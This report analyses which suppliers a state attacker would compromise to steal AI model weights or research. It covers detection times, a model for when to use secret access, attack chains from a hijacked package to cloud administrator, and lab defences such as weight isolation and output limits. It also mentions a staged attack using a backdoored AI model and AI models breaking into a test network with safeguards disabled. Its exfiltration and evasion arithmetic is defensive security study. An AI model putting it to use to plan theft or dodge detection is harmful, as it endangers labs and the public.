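A state that attacks suppliers often has to choose between a method that is hard to detect but takes a lot of work, such as corrupting a chip driver, and an easier one that is more likely to be noticed, such as hijacking a software package. People who rank drivers or cloud providers first tend to assume that secrecy is worth the extra work. Those who put packages first tend to assume that discovery would do the state little harm and that it could try again.

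Which of them is right depends on how quickly defenders find such attacks and how much the attacker then loses.

### Hours for packages, months for updates

| Supplier class | Example | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source package, hijacked | LiteLLM (October 2026) | Half an hour |
| Open-source package, hijacked | axios | Under three hours |
| Open-source package, trusted maintainer | xz utils | About five weeks |
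| Developer service | JumpCloud | Five days |
| Developer service | Drift | About 12 days |
| Cloud control plane | Microsoft's stolen signing key | About a month |
| Updates of ordinary programs | CCleaner | About a month |
| Updates of ordinary programs | Notepad++ | About six months |
| Updates of ordinary programs | SolarWinds | About nine months |
| Chip drivers and firmware | No known corrupted release from a major AI-chip vendor | Unknown |
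| Network appliances, for comparison | BRICKSTORM | 393 days on average |

Attacks through updates to ordinary programs are the closest comparison for a corrupted driver, so a driver attack might go undetected for months. But detection times vary a lot within a class of attack. An attack seems to go undetected for longer when fewer people receive the malicious code or can inspect it. For instance, the October LiteLLM attacker went unreported for eleven days before publishing anything.

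The times also leave out preparation, such as deceiving the axios maintainer or earning trust at xz utils.

Removing a package doesn't remove an attacker who has already moved from it to other systems. In three hours at 100 megabits per second, an intruder could copy 135 gigabytes, or about 7 per cent of a two-terabyte model. The intruder could also use that time to steal passwords and keys, then return later through an ordinary login. A short time to discovery in the table is therefore a bigger obstacle for an attacker who has to finish the theft before being found than for one who only needs a way in.

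### Four months for a typical spy

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on the company's investigations of all kinds of intrusions. It puts the median dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery, at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean workers who got jobs under false identities.

An intruder with 122 days could copy a two-terabyte model at about 1.5 megabits per second, a rate that might not stand out at a company that moves large files all day. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on the connection out of the protected area, but the limit would have to be very low to protect the weights from a typical undetected spy.

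Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases. Outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in the other 14 per cent, usually to demand money. A spy won't demand a ransom, so a lab must rely on its own staff or an outsider to discover the intrusion.

The true times are probably longer than these figures suggest, because the figures cover only intrusions that someone has found, and those still hidden may be the longest. RAND wrote in 2024 that most operations by advanced, persistent hacking groups last for years before discovery. That is hard to reconcile with a median of four months unless companies like Mandiant never see many of the longest operations.

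### What the logs can show

Discovery also depends on what a victim's computers record. Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) staged seven supply-chain attacks on test machines and tried to reconstruct each one from the logs (*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*).

Two of the attacks used Python packages with misleading names, two used npm packages, and one used malware from the 3CX campaign. In another, the attacker found leftover credentials in an automated build system and altered the software it produced. The last began with an AI model that contained a hidden trigger. The researchers ran normal activity in the background, such as browsing and software updates, so the logs included ordinary events as well as the attacks. In one npm case, 51 of 188,270 records contained a known trace of the attack.

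They then looked for five kinds of step: installation, sign-in, download, connection to an outside machine, and transfer of data out. They found 39 per cent of the expected steps in the best single source of logs and 48 per cent in all the sources together. The figure for the best pairs of sources was 64 per cent, but the researchers had such pairs for only three of the seven attacks, so it can't be fairly compared with the other two.

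When the researchers checked by hand, they found that all 14 missing steps had left evidence in the victims' own logs. Their deliberately cautious rules had overlooked the evidence in ten cases, and the evidence was ambiguous in the other four. A skilled analyst with a reason to look could probably do better than the rules did.

The blind spots were mostly in the middle of the attacks. In a second count, the researchers checked whether each stage had left any recognisable trace. They found traces of every instance of entry, outside connection and data transfer, but of only 6 of the 16 instances in which the attacker explored the machine, gathered files or took credentials. A lab in this position might learn that an intruder had come in and sent something out, but not whether a rival state now had its best training method.

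Tan and colleagues measured how completely they could reconstruct an attack, not how soon anyone would have noticed it. They also left out the hijacking of maintainers' accounts, which is how the axios attack began. Their results don't support a ranking of supplier classes. They recovered three of four steps in one npm attack and only one of four in the 3CX and build-system attacks, but they also recovered only one step from one of the Python packages. How carefully an attacker hides seems to matter at least as much as which supplier the attack comes through.

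### Each victim is another chance of discovery

The earlier estimates of whether any customer would notice an attack all use one formula. If each of n victims independently has a probability d of finding it in time, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each victim independently has a 5 per cent chance (d) of discovering the attack, an attack on ten victims has about a 60 per cent chance of staying hidden, and one on 100 victims has only a 0.6 per cent chance. With 14 or more victims, the attack is more likely to be discovered than to stay hidden.

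In practice, the SolarWinds attackers did better than that, pursuing about 100 victims and staying hidden for about nine months. They would have had an even chance of doing this if each victim independently had about a 0.7 per cent chance of finding them over the whole period. They may have been lucky or very careful, or the victims' chances may not have been independent.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that victims find the attack independently, because many companies buy the same security products. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that those products can recognise the malware, and that each victim has a 10 per cent chance of finding it if they can and no chance otherwise. Each victim's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but an attack on 100 victims now stays hidden about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent if detection were independent. An attacker can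 also buy the common products and test the malware against them first, which further improves its chance of staying hidden.

Once somebody discovers an attack and publishes what to look for, every other victim may be searching for the same file within a day. The BRICKSTORM intruders varied their malware, which made their campaign more like many separate attacks, because a file found at one victim was less useful for detecting the intrusion at others.

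Selective delivery helps the attacker by lowering n, as with Notepad++, or by lowering d for customers whose copy of the code stays dormant. It helps less if the few chosen victims are unusually watchful.

### When a state should use what it has

An agency with a secret way into a supplier can use it now or save it for later. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a simple model of this choice, which applies whether the way in is a secret flaw, a stolen key or a recruited insider.

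Each year the agency sees the stakes, which are how much it could gain by acting now. Stealth, S, is the chance that the capability will still work next year if the agency uses it now, and persistence, P, is the same chance if the agency leaves it alone. The discount factor, w, is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today, and V is the value of owning the capability.

If the agency acts, it collects the stakes, s, and keeps a capability with an expected future value of wSV. If it waits, it collects nothing and keeps wPV. Acting is better when s + wSV is more than wPV, which means that the agency should act when the stakes exceed

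T = w(P − S)V

The threshold T is the part of the capability's future value that the agency expects to lose by using it.

V depends on the threshold too, because a capability is worth more to an owner who uses it at the right times. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agency then acts in a share 1 − T of years and gains (1 + T)/2 on average when it does, so

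V = ½(1 − T²) ÷ [1 − wP + w(P − S)(1 − T)]

Solving the two equations together gives the threshold and V. With w = 0.9 and P = 0.95, a quiet capability (S = 0.8) has a threshold of about 0.26 and a V of about 1.90, so the agency should act in roughly three years out of four. For a noisy capability (S = 0.2), the threshold rises to about 0.53 and V falls to about 0.78, so the agency should wait for stakes in the upper half of the range.

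Using the noisy capability adds 75 percentage points to the chance of losing it, compared with 15 for the quiet one. This difference is large enough that the attacker has more reason to protect the noisy capability, even though it is worth less than half as much.

The number of victims, n, links this model to the earlier calculation. If each victim has a 5 per cent chance of finding the attack within a year, and one discovery ends it, then S is roughly P × (1 − 0.05)ⁿ. S is about 0.8 with three victims and about 0.2 with 30. An agency that uses a supplier to attack three labs can therefore accept much lower stakes than one that attacks 30 companies, although the second also has more to gain.

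### Where the model fits and where it doesn't

Axelrod and Iliev tested the model against a few cases, including Stuxnet. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, and a fix for any of them could have weakened it, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers also hid it well, and it went undetected for 17 months. Low persistence and good concealment both favour early use, and Stuxnet apparently was used early.

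The paper's counterexample is China's decision in 2010 to cut off exports of rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in other sources, so the threat of another cutoff lost much of its force. The paper argues that China should have saved the cutoff for something bigger. The case suggests that predictions of a state's choices can be wrong if they assume it will act rationally.

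The way attackers used the stolen Microsoft key fits the model fairly well. The key had stayed valid for years, and they used it shortly before an important diplomatic trip. Under the model, an attacker would save a key with high persistence and a good chance of discovery for such an occasion.

For AI labs, the most doubtful assumption is that next year's stakes come from the same distribution as this year's. An agency has more reason to wait if models keep becoming more valuable, or if most of the value lies in rare events, such as a lab automating its own research. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their exposure by what they see when the stakes are low, because the attacker may be holding something back. A year with no detected attacks on the labs is therefore weak evidence that their suppliers haven't been compromised.

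The model also has only one attacker with one capability. An agency has less reason to wait if it fears that another country will use the same flaw first and expose it. The model includes political damage only if someone subtracts it from the stakes, and nobody outside the agency can measure S, P or V precisely. The thresholds are more useful for showing whether a change favors attacking now or waiting than for predicting an attack.

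### How long a secret flaw lasts

The best-known evidence on how long flaws stay secret is RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), which is now old. It covers 207 flaws, and the tools that exploited them, from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private research group that RAND treated as a stand-in for a state. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the group's secret flaws.

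People in the trade disputed this at the time. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that supplied zero-days to law enforcement, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. RAND and Brown may have been looking at different products. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that RAND counted only public disclosures. If a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps quiet, the flaw still works and RAND's count misses the discovery.

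The disagreement makes a large difference in Axelrod and Iliev's model. If flaws disappear at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years gives a P of about 0.87, and an average life of one year gives about 0.37. The table keeps w at 0.9.

| Capability | P | S | Threshold T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, from the earlier example | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Noisy, from the earlier example | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
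| Noisy, average life of 6.9 years | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Noisy, average life of one year | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

With the shorter life, an agency should use the flaw on almost anything worth having, since it will probably lose the flaw anyway.

A separate RAND report puts the average life of flaws in the infrastructure software that businesses run at 1,115 days, about three years, which is longer than for other categories. This category roughly matches the software that runs clouds and data centres, but it is too broad to be much use in judging any one supplier.

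### What each class would burn

| Supplier class | What the attacker would lose | What might still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud control planes | The signing key or flaw, at every customer, within days | Administrator accounts planted at customers |
| Chip drivers | Access to the vendor's build system, with all its other uses | Flaws, at customers who update slowly |
| Firmware | Access to the supplier | Implants on machines that nobody checks, and other firmware flaws |
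| Open-source packages | An account and some malware, or a trusted identity that took years to build | Stolen passwords and keys that nobody cancels |
| Developer services | One app's tokens, or a foothold in a major sign-in provider | Tokens that nobody knows about |

The last column matters because discovery seldom makes an attacker lose everything at once. Axelrod and Iliev cite research which found that about 30 per cent of published flaws still had no fix after a month.

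States reuse their tools, as RAND notes, so a tool's purchase price is a poor guide to these losses. Under the model, the expected cost of one more attack is the added chance of losing the tool times the cost of replacing it, plus the wages of the people who run the operation. If a browser flaw would cost $500,000 to replace, an attack that adds 15 percentage points to the chance of losing it has an expected cost of $75,000 before wages, rising to $375,000 if the attack adds 75 points.

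Easy replacement also lowers the threshold, because an agency never loses more than the cost of an equivalent capability. If the noisy capability from the first example had a substitute that cost 0.1, on the scale where the highest possible stakes are 1, the threshold would drop from 0.53 to about 0.07. Easy replacement is the best argument for packages, because a fake account is very noisy but an agency that can make another one has little reason to save it.

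An attacker may be unable to replace access to a chip vendor's build system at any price, so the full threshold applies. The value of attacking a frontier lab might still exceed it, but the attacker would have to weigh that attack against every other use of the same access.

The BRICKSTORM intrusions showed, however, that an attacker can stay hidden without using access that is hard to obtain. An agency that can do this doesn't have to choose between a valuable supplier and a software package whose compromise would be noticed quickly. It therefore has the most reason to use hard-won supplier access against labs that have closed off the easier ways to stay hidden.

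### AI finds flaws for both sides

Much of the evidence on flaws comes from a time when people had to find them by hand. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that both models succeeded in every completed run, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

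The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which a state could do if it stole a model or trained its own. The result is good evidence that break-ins have become easier. But the network had no active defenders, so the test could not show how soon a watchful lab would notice a break-in.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump between the same two generations of model in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard tasks and from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" tasks, so attacking the most difficult targets may still require human experts.

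Defenders are using AI to find flaws too. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. The kernel project gives a vulnerability number to almost any bug that might affect security, so its total includes many that no attacker would want. Horne credits AI with finding and fixing flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) had already told organisations to get ready for a wave of patches.

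This lowers persistence. Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that a larger effort to find flaws would make each flaw more likely to disappear before its owner used it. Owners would use their flaws sooner and for lower stakes, and the price of a flaw would fall. If AI cut the average life of a secret flaw from 6.9 years to one, the threshold for the noisy capability would drop from 0.44 to 0.09. An agency that had been saving a driver flaw to use against a foreign ministry might use it on an AI lab this year instead.

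Better detection would have the opposite effect, because lower stealth raises the threshold, but it is less clear that defenders are improving as quickly at detection. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (reported in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's AI agent can break things as it experiments, but a company will hesitate to let an agent shut down the company's servers on a suspicion.

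The effect should also differ between supplier classes. AI code scanning can find a flaw in a driver or a server controller, but it can't find a stolen signing key, a bribed engineer or an intruder in a vendor's build system. So AI gives a state a reason to exploit the flaws it knows about soon, and may make its other kinds of access more valuable by comparison. Access through a trusted maintainer falls in between, because AI reviewers might catch a backdoor the maintainer adds even if they can't tell who the maintainer works for.

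A wave of fixes also makes slow updating more dangerous, because attackers can study each fix to help them find the flaw it repairs, and AI can speed up that work.

By early November 2026, experts had not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in fixes. That could mean that attackers are slower to adopt AI than the tests suggest, or that defenders are closing flaws in time. But it is too early to rule out a rise in espionage. If spies still go undetected for a median of 122 days, about half of the intrusions that began in early July would still have been hidden when Horne spoke.

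## How the order changes with the attacker's aim and the lab's defences

An attacker who stays hidden for months gains little if the access doesn't reach anything useful. Some people rank cloud providers or chip drivers first because of the permissions that come with them. Others favour packages or developer services, arguing that an intruder can start with very few permissions and gain more.

### From one employee's key to a whole cloud account

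Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the clearest public example of working upwards. In August 2025 attackers put malicious code into Nx, a popular free toolkit for building software. When an employee at one company opened a code editor with an Nx plug-in, the plug-in updated itself and ran the code. The malware stole the employee's GitHub key and posted it in a public repository.

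A group that Google calls UNC6426 then explored the company's private code and obtained the credentials of an automated account. That account could take on a role in the company's Amazon cloud that had far more permissions than it needed. The group used the role to create a new administrator, and had full control of the cloud account less than 72 hours after the theft of one employee's key. It copied stored files, shut down production servers and published the company's private code. The company noticed the attack three days after the first compromise and quickly removed the group.

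Google does not link this attack to a state, and a spy would have skipped the destruction. But a North Korean state group probably took a similar path through a cryptocurrency company in 2025. According to Google Cloud, the group tricked a developer into running a malicious file, moved from the developer's laptop to the company's cloud, and took over a powerful account belonging to the automated build system. The group got in without using a supplier and eventually stole several million dollars.

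Google presumably chose these cases because they were dramatic, and it doesn't say how many other Nx victims lost their cloud accounts. Malicious software from a supplier accounted for only 3 per cent of the cloud and online-service intrusions that Mandiant investigated in the second half of 2025, compared with 21 per cent for compromised relationships with other organisations.

Neither group compromised the cloud provider's own control plane. But each gained much of the access to one customer that control of the provider would have given it to thousands.

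### Single classes or chains?

A ranking can treat each class as a starting point and count the further access it gives an attacker. Rating packages only by what they can read on a laptop would miss that access.

Suppose a lab's ordinary cloud account can read its model weights. A state that starts with packages has a 0.5 chance of running its code on a useful machine without being caught in time. It then has a 0.5 chance of getting into the lab's code hosting, a 0.5 chance of becoming a cloud administrator from there, and a 0.8 chance of reaching the weights. A state that starts with a developer service skips the laptop:

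packages: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10

developer services: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20

The first 0.5 would be too high for a single malicious package, but ten independent attempts, each with a 7 per cent chance of success, would have about that chance of succeeding at least once.

If the lab moves its weights to machines that the ordinary cloud account can't read, the chance of reaching them from that account might drop from 0.8 to 0.16, which would cut both results by four-fifths. If it stops build accounts from creating administrators, the chance of getting from code hosting to the cloud might drop from 0.5 to 0.05, which would cut both results by nine-tenths. The lab can make either change without knowing which supplier the attacker will choose.

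So chains are better than single ratings for predicting where a state would start, but single ratings are still useful for working out why a chain succeeds and where to break it.

### The five classes side by side

Each cell gives a rating, the confidence in it and the main reason.

| Class | Reach | Privilege | Detection risk | Burned capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud control planes | High; medium confidence. One provider serves two to four of the five labs, but contracts don't show what runs where. | Very high; medium confidence. The provider can read stored data and appoint administrators. | Moderate; low confidence. One victim caught Storm-0558 after a month. | Very high; medium confidence. The same access could open government accounts. |
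| Chip drivers | High; high confidence. Four labs use NVIDIA's chips. | Very high; high confidence. Drivers handle the weights directly. | Moderate; low confidence. Many people test them, but there is no known case to measure. | Very high; medium confidence. NVIDIA's software runs in many other places a state cares about. |
| Firmware | Moderate; low confidence. Labs rarely publish what their servers use. | High; medium confidence. It can take over a server but may need another step to reach a running model. | Low to moderate; low confidence. Few organisations inspect it. | High; low confidence. Other firmware flaws could partly replace the access. |
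| Open-source packages | Very high; high confidence. Every lab builds with them. | Moderate; medium confidence. It depends on which machine runs the package. | High; high confidence. Outsiders caught several hijacked packages within hours. | Low; high confidence. A North Korean group lost axios and attacked again within three months. |
| Developer services | Moderate; low confidence. No public list shows which labs use which. | High for research, low for weights; medium confidence. They hold code and discussion. | Moderate; medium confidence. Known cases lasted from days to weeks. | Low to moderate; medium confidence. A state can look for another connected app. |

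The package ratings are for hijacked packages. A trusted maintainer's identity is harder to detect and costs much more to lose.

### A different order for each aim

Ranking the suppliers from these ratings takes guesswork. The numbers below are for a lab that rents cloud machines and keeps its weights apart from its ordinary work systems. They assume the state can get into any of the five suppliers. The last four columns give the chance that the state, at each lab it reaches, achieves the aim and stays hidden long enough.

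| Class | Labs | Burned | Copying weights | Stealing research | Sabotage | Standing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud control planes | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Chip drivers | 4 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Firmware | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Packages | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Developer services | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

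With the formula from the opening section, cloud control planes score 3 × 0.25 − 0.50 = 0.25 for weights.

| Aim | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Cloud (0.25) | Drivers (0.22) | Packages (0.08) | Developer services (0.03) | Firmware (0.00) |
| Stealing research | Developer services (0.55) | Cloud (0.40) | Packages (0.28) | Firmware (−0.10) | Drivers (−0.18) |
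| Sabotage | Developer services (0.15) | Drivers (0.10) | Packages (0.08) | Cloud (−0.05) | Firmware (−0.14) |
| Standing access | Firmware (0.50) | Cloud (0.25) | Developer services (0.19) | Packages (0.13) | Drivers (0.10) |

A negative score means that the state should save its access for something else.

A state that wants to steal model weights would rank cloud providers and drivers about equally. If it wants standing access, it would rank firmware first, because compromised firmware survives a reinstallation. A lab eventually replaces its drivers, so the state would have to corrupt the new release too.

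The sabotage order is the weakest. Services that build or store code rank high in it because changing that code is a direct way to change how a lab trains its models. But reviewers may notice the change, and a state might prefer to poison public training data instead of attacking a supplier.

### Why research favours other suppliers

Weights are a few very large files that a lab can confine to a few servers. Even RAND's SL2, a modest security level, keeps them off laptops, which rules out a group of attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to keep research off laptops too, because people have to discuss and apply it to do their jobs.

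A catalogue of 44 ways to steal research draws on a May 2025 workshop and consultations with 20 specialists in AI and security. Six of the methods are not in RAND's earlier list of ways to steal model weights. These six, which include drawing a researcher into conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder, would be nearly useless for copying terabytes of weights.

They name Slack, GitHub and Notion among the vendors that could leak research, along with cloud providers that store research code, security tools that can read the codebase, and contractors. An AI coding assistant is another risk, since it may show an employee material from a project the employee isn't allowed to see. A lab at the fourth of their five security levels would allow only assistants that run on its own systems.

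A compromised chip driver is a poor tool for stealing research. It can read what passes through the server, but a discussion of why an experiment failed may never reach that server. However, a state that steals a model's weights can also learn some of the methods used to produce them.

A lab can protect its weights and its research at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its research at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. A flexible attacker facing such a lab would move from the first row of the table to the second, where developer services rank first.

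### Isolating the weights

Isolating the weights blocks attacks that start on a laptop. At SL3, RAND calls for weights to be kept in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't used for less secure work. At SL4, it calls for a physically separate system with a few controlled connections, which it suspects standard cloud service can't provide. A lab that meets SL4 has therefore also removed much of the ordinary cloud provider's access.

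The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by putting the lab's protected work on a network with no outside connections and keeping the weights there in "Weight Enclaves" that run only approved and signed code. Each enclave has to fit in one building. Data too large for an enclave's outgoing connection would travel on encrypted storage devices, so training one model across several sites might become infeasible.

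This isolation leaves an attacker almost no direct route to the weights through packages and developer services. The machines still need chips, drivers, firmware and code from elsewhere.

### Limiting what leaves

A limit on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the intruder. RAND suggests that hardware should limit the data an SL4 setup can send out in a year to at most about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, so a complete copy would take 20 years.

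But a thief may not need a complete copy. RAND notes that models can work fairly well with only four bits per weight, and that part of some models might be dangerous on its own. It advises labs to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the full size. On that assumption, the thief needs only 200 gigabytes, which takes two years to steal under the same limit. A lab can restore the 20 years by setting the limit at 5 per cent of the effective size.

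Long-running theft on this scale has happened elsewhere. Google Cloud reports that the Iran-linked group UNC1549 kept access to one victim for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right may depend on how much the lab needs to send. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. They also assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs, and they call for other protections where that isn't true.

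### Confidential computing and its gaps

Confidential computing stops the cloud provider from reading weights while they are in use. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but in mid-2024 they didn't consider it ready for routine use on AI chips. In RAND's version, the protected area creates and keeps the decryption key, runs only audited, signed code, and outputs only the model's answers.

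Thiergart and colleagues warn that even if the code is signed, an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get data out. They suggest that the chip could check the order of operations, or that labs could let it run only larger blocks of code that they have tested for leaks.

Confidential computing also depends on the chip's firmware. An attacker who changes that firmware can turn off the memory protection, the encryption and the mechanism that proves which software is running. Changing the chip during manufacture could bypass all of these protections. Confidential computing therefore lowers cloud providers in the order and raises the companies that make the chips and their firmware.

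### Waiting to update

Delaying updates mainly stops malicious packages that are discovered quickly. If waiting cuts the chance that the first step of the package chain succeeds from 0.5 to 0.05, the chance of reaching the weights at the less protected lab falls from 0.10 to 0.01. Waiting does nothing against a stolen token, and little against a corrupted driver that stays hidden for months.

Waiting to install updates also conflicts with other advice. At SL3, RAND recommends installing critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on production systems. If Dependabot's default three-day wait applied to urgent fixes, it would be too long for an employee's laptop. Attackers also move quickly. Google Cloud saw criminals exploit a serious flaw in React, a popular web toolkit, about 48 hours after its disclosure.

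A lab can install urgent fixes quickly and wait longer before installing other new versions. For urgent fixes, Google recommends blocking the attack at the edge of the network within 24 hours and installing the full fix within 72, which leaves some time to examine the fix. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to pin the versions of the packages they use and audit them from level 3 upwards.

### Fewer suppliers, or two in a row

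Restricting suppliers removes whole routes of attack, but it is hard to do. At SL4, RAND would let sensitive machines run only reviewed applications, and it expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. The lab would have to put great effort into securing them or build its own. RAND also wants the code in all hardware audited, and sees a particularly large gap in AI chips and network cards. At SL5, software would have to come from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source.

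A lab can write its own replacement for a small software package, but it can't easily make its own advanced AI chips. A lab that cuts the number of suppliers it relies on is therefore left with the ones that are hardest to replace.

Using a second supplier helps only if the attacker has to compromise both. Thiergart and colleagues want every link between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different manufacturer. If a state has a 10 per cent chance of compromising each device, independently, it has a 1 per cent chance of compromising both. But if a lab keeps a complete model on each of two makes of AI chip, the state needs to compromise only one make, and at the same odds its chance rises from 10 to 19 per cent.

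### How isolation changes the order

The table gives scores for copying weights from three kinds of lab. At an open lab, the ordinary cloud account can read the weights. The separated lab is the one in the earlier tables. The isolated lab has no outside connection to its weights, runs only approved code and enforces an output limit. In the last column, each success is worth ten times as much, so the burn counts for a tenth of its usual value.

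| Class | Open lab | Separated lab | Isolated lab | Isolated lab, more valuable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud control planes | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.47 | −0.02 |
| Chip drivers | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| Firmware | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| Packages | 0.48 | 0.08 | −0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| Developer services | 0.35 | 0.03 | −0.04 | Under 0.01 |

Packages and developer services rank first at the open lab because they take little effort to compromise and give an attacker access to everything else. Separating the weights is enough by itself to move cloud providers and drivers ahead of them.

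At the isolated lab every score is negative, so an ordinary operation would do better with another method, perhaps an insider. The order in the last column applies only to a state that wants the model badly enough to risk its best access. Drivers and firmware rank highest in that column because their code still runs on the machines that hold the weights. Each is scored with a 0.04 chance of success per lab, assuming the state also needs an insider or a fault in the output limit to get the copy out.

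A more valuable model also changes the order at the open lab. Cloud providers then score 0.70 and packages 0.50, because the state no longer cares much about losing the access it uses. Packages rank first at open labs only for attackers who want to preserve their best access.

Isolation protects less against sabotage, because the lab still has to bring in outside data. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to hold and screen all outside data before use, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned data made by a sophisticated attacker.

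### Changing one rating at a time

Each row changes one number for the separated lab and leaves the others alone.

| Change | What moves |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider exposes two labs instead of three | Cloud falls to last or joint last for every aim except research, where it is third |
| Losing cloud access costs 0.25 instead of 0.50 | Cloud leads for weights, research and sabotage, and ties with firmware for standing access |
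| The chance of copying weights through a driver is 0.20 instead of 0.18 | Drivers pass cloud for weights |
| The state has only a one-in-five chance of getting its code into a driver release | Drivers fall from second to third for weights |
| Shared firmware exposes four labs instead of two | Firmware rises from last to first for weights |
| Sabotage through a developer service burns 0.30 instead of 0.05 | Developer services fall from first to fourth for sabotage |

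The cloud's rank changes most easily, and it depends heavily on how much a state would mind losing its access, which defenders can't observe. When the attacker wants to steal model weights, firmware's rank depends on how many labs run code from the same supplier. Labs could find this out by comparing supplier lists privately, without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

Developer services stay first for research in five of the six tests. Packages never rank first or last at the separated lab.

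### What labs should do first

The easiest useful step for a lab is to remove its automated build accounts' permission to create administrators, and to set an immediate alarm for any attempt to do so. Google Cloud thinks that removing this permission would have stopped or greatly delayed the Nx attackers. This step works against attacks through both packages and developer services, and the lab doesn't have to change suppliers.

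The lab should next separate the weights and limit what can leave, basing the limit on the model's effective size. To protect its research, the lab needs to know which outside services hold it and which apps can read those services. Confidential computing is worth adding on rented machines, but a lab that hasn't restricted its build accounts has probably left attackers an easier way in.

New chip features take years, so some of the hardware work has to start alongside the other defences, even though it matters most at a lab that has already finished those. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to require security features in chip contracts while the vendor is still designing the chip, then test a sample before accepting delivery.

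### What suppliers and governments can add

The priorities for large suppliers are frequent key replacement and full customer logs at cloud providers, chips that control access to their own memory, and app tokens that work only on the app's usual network. Small suppliers matter too. Under RAND's SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material should be about as secure as the lab. A small company may not be able to afford that unless the labs help pay.

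Labs may need governments for some defences. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the most capable states, and suggest that labs may need government help with vetting. They also note that government contractors can buy stronger network encryption devices than other companies can. RAND expects that, at SL5, the national-security community will tell labs which hardware makers to trust.

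The most valuable help an intelligence agency can give a lab may be warnings. The agency might learn long before any customer that a rival state has compromised a firmware maker or a cloud provider, but the lab can't act on that unless the agency shares it.
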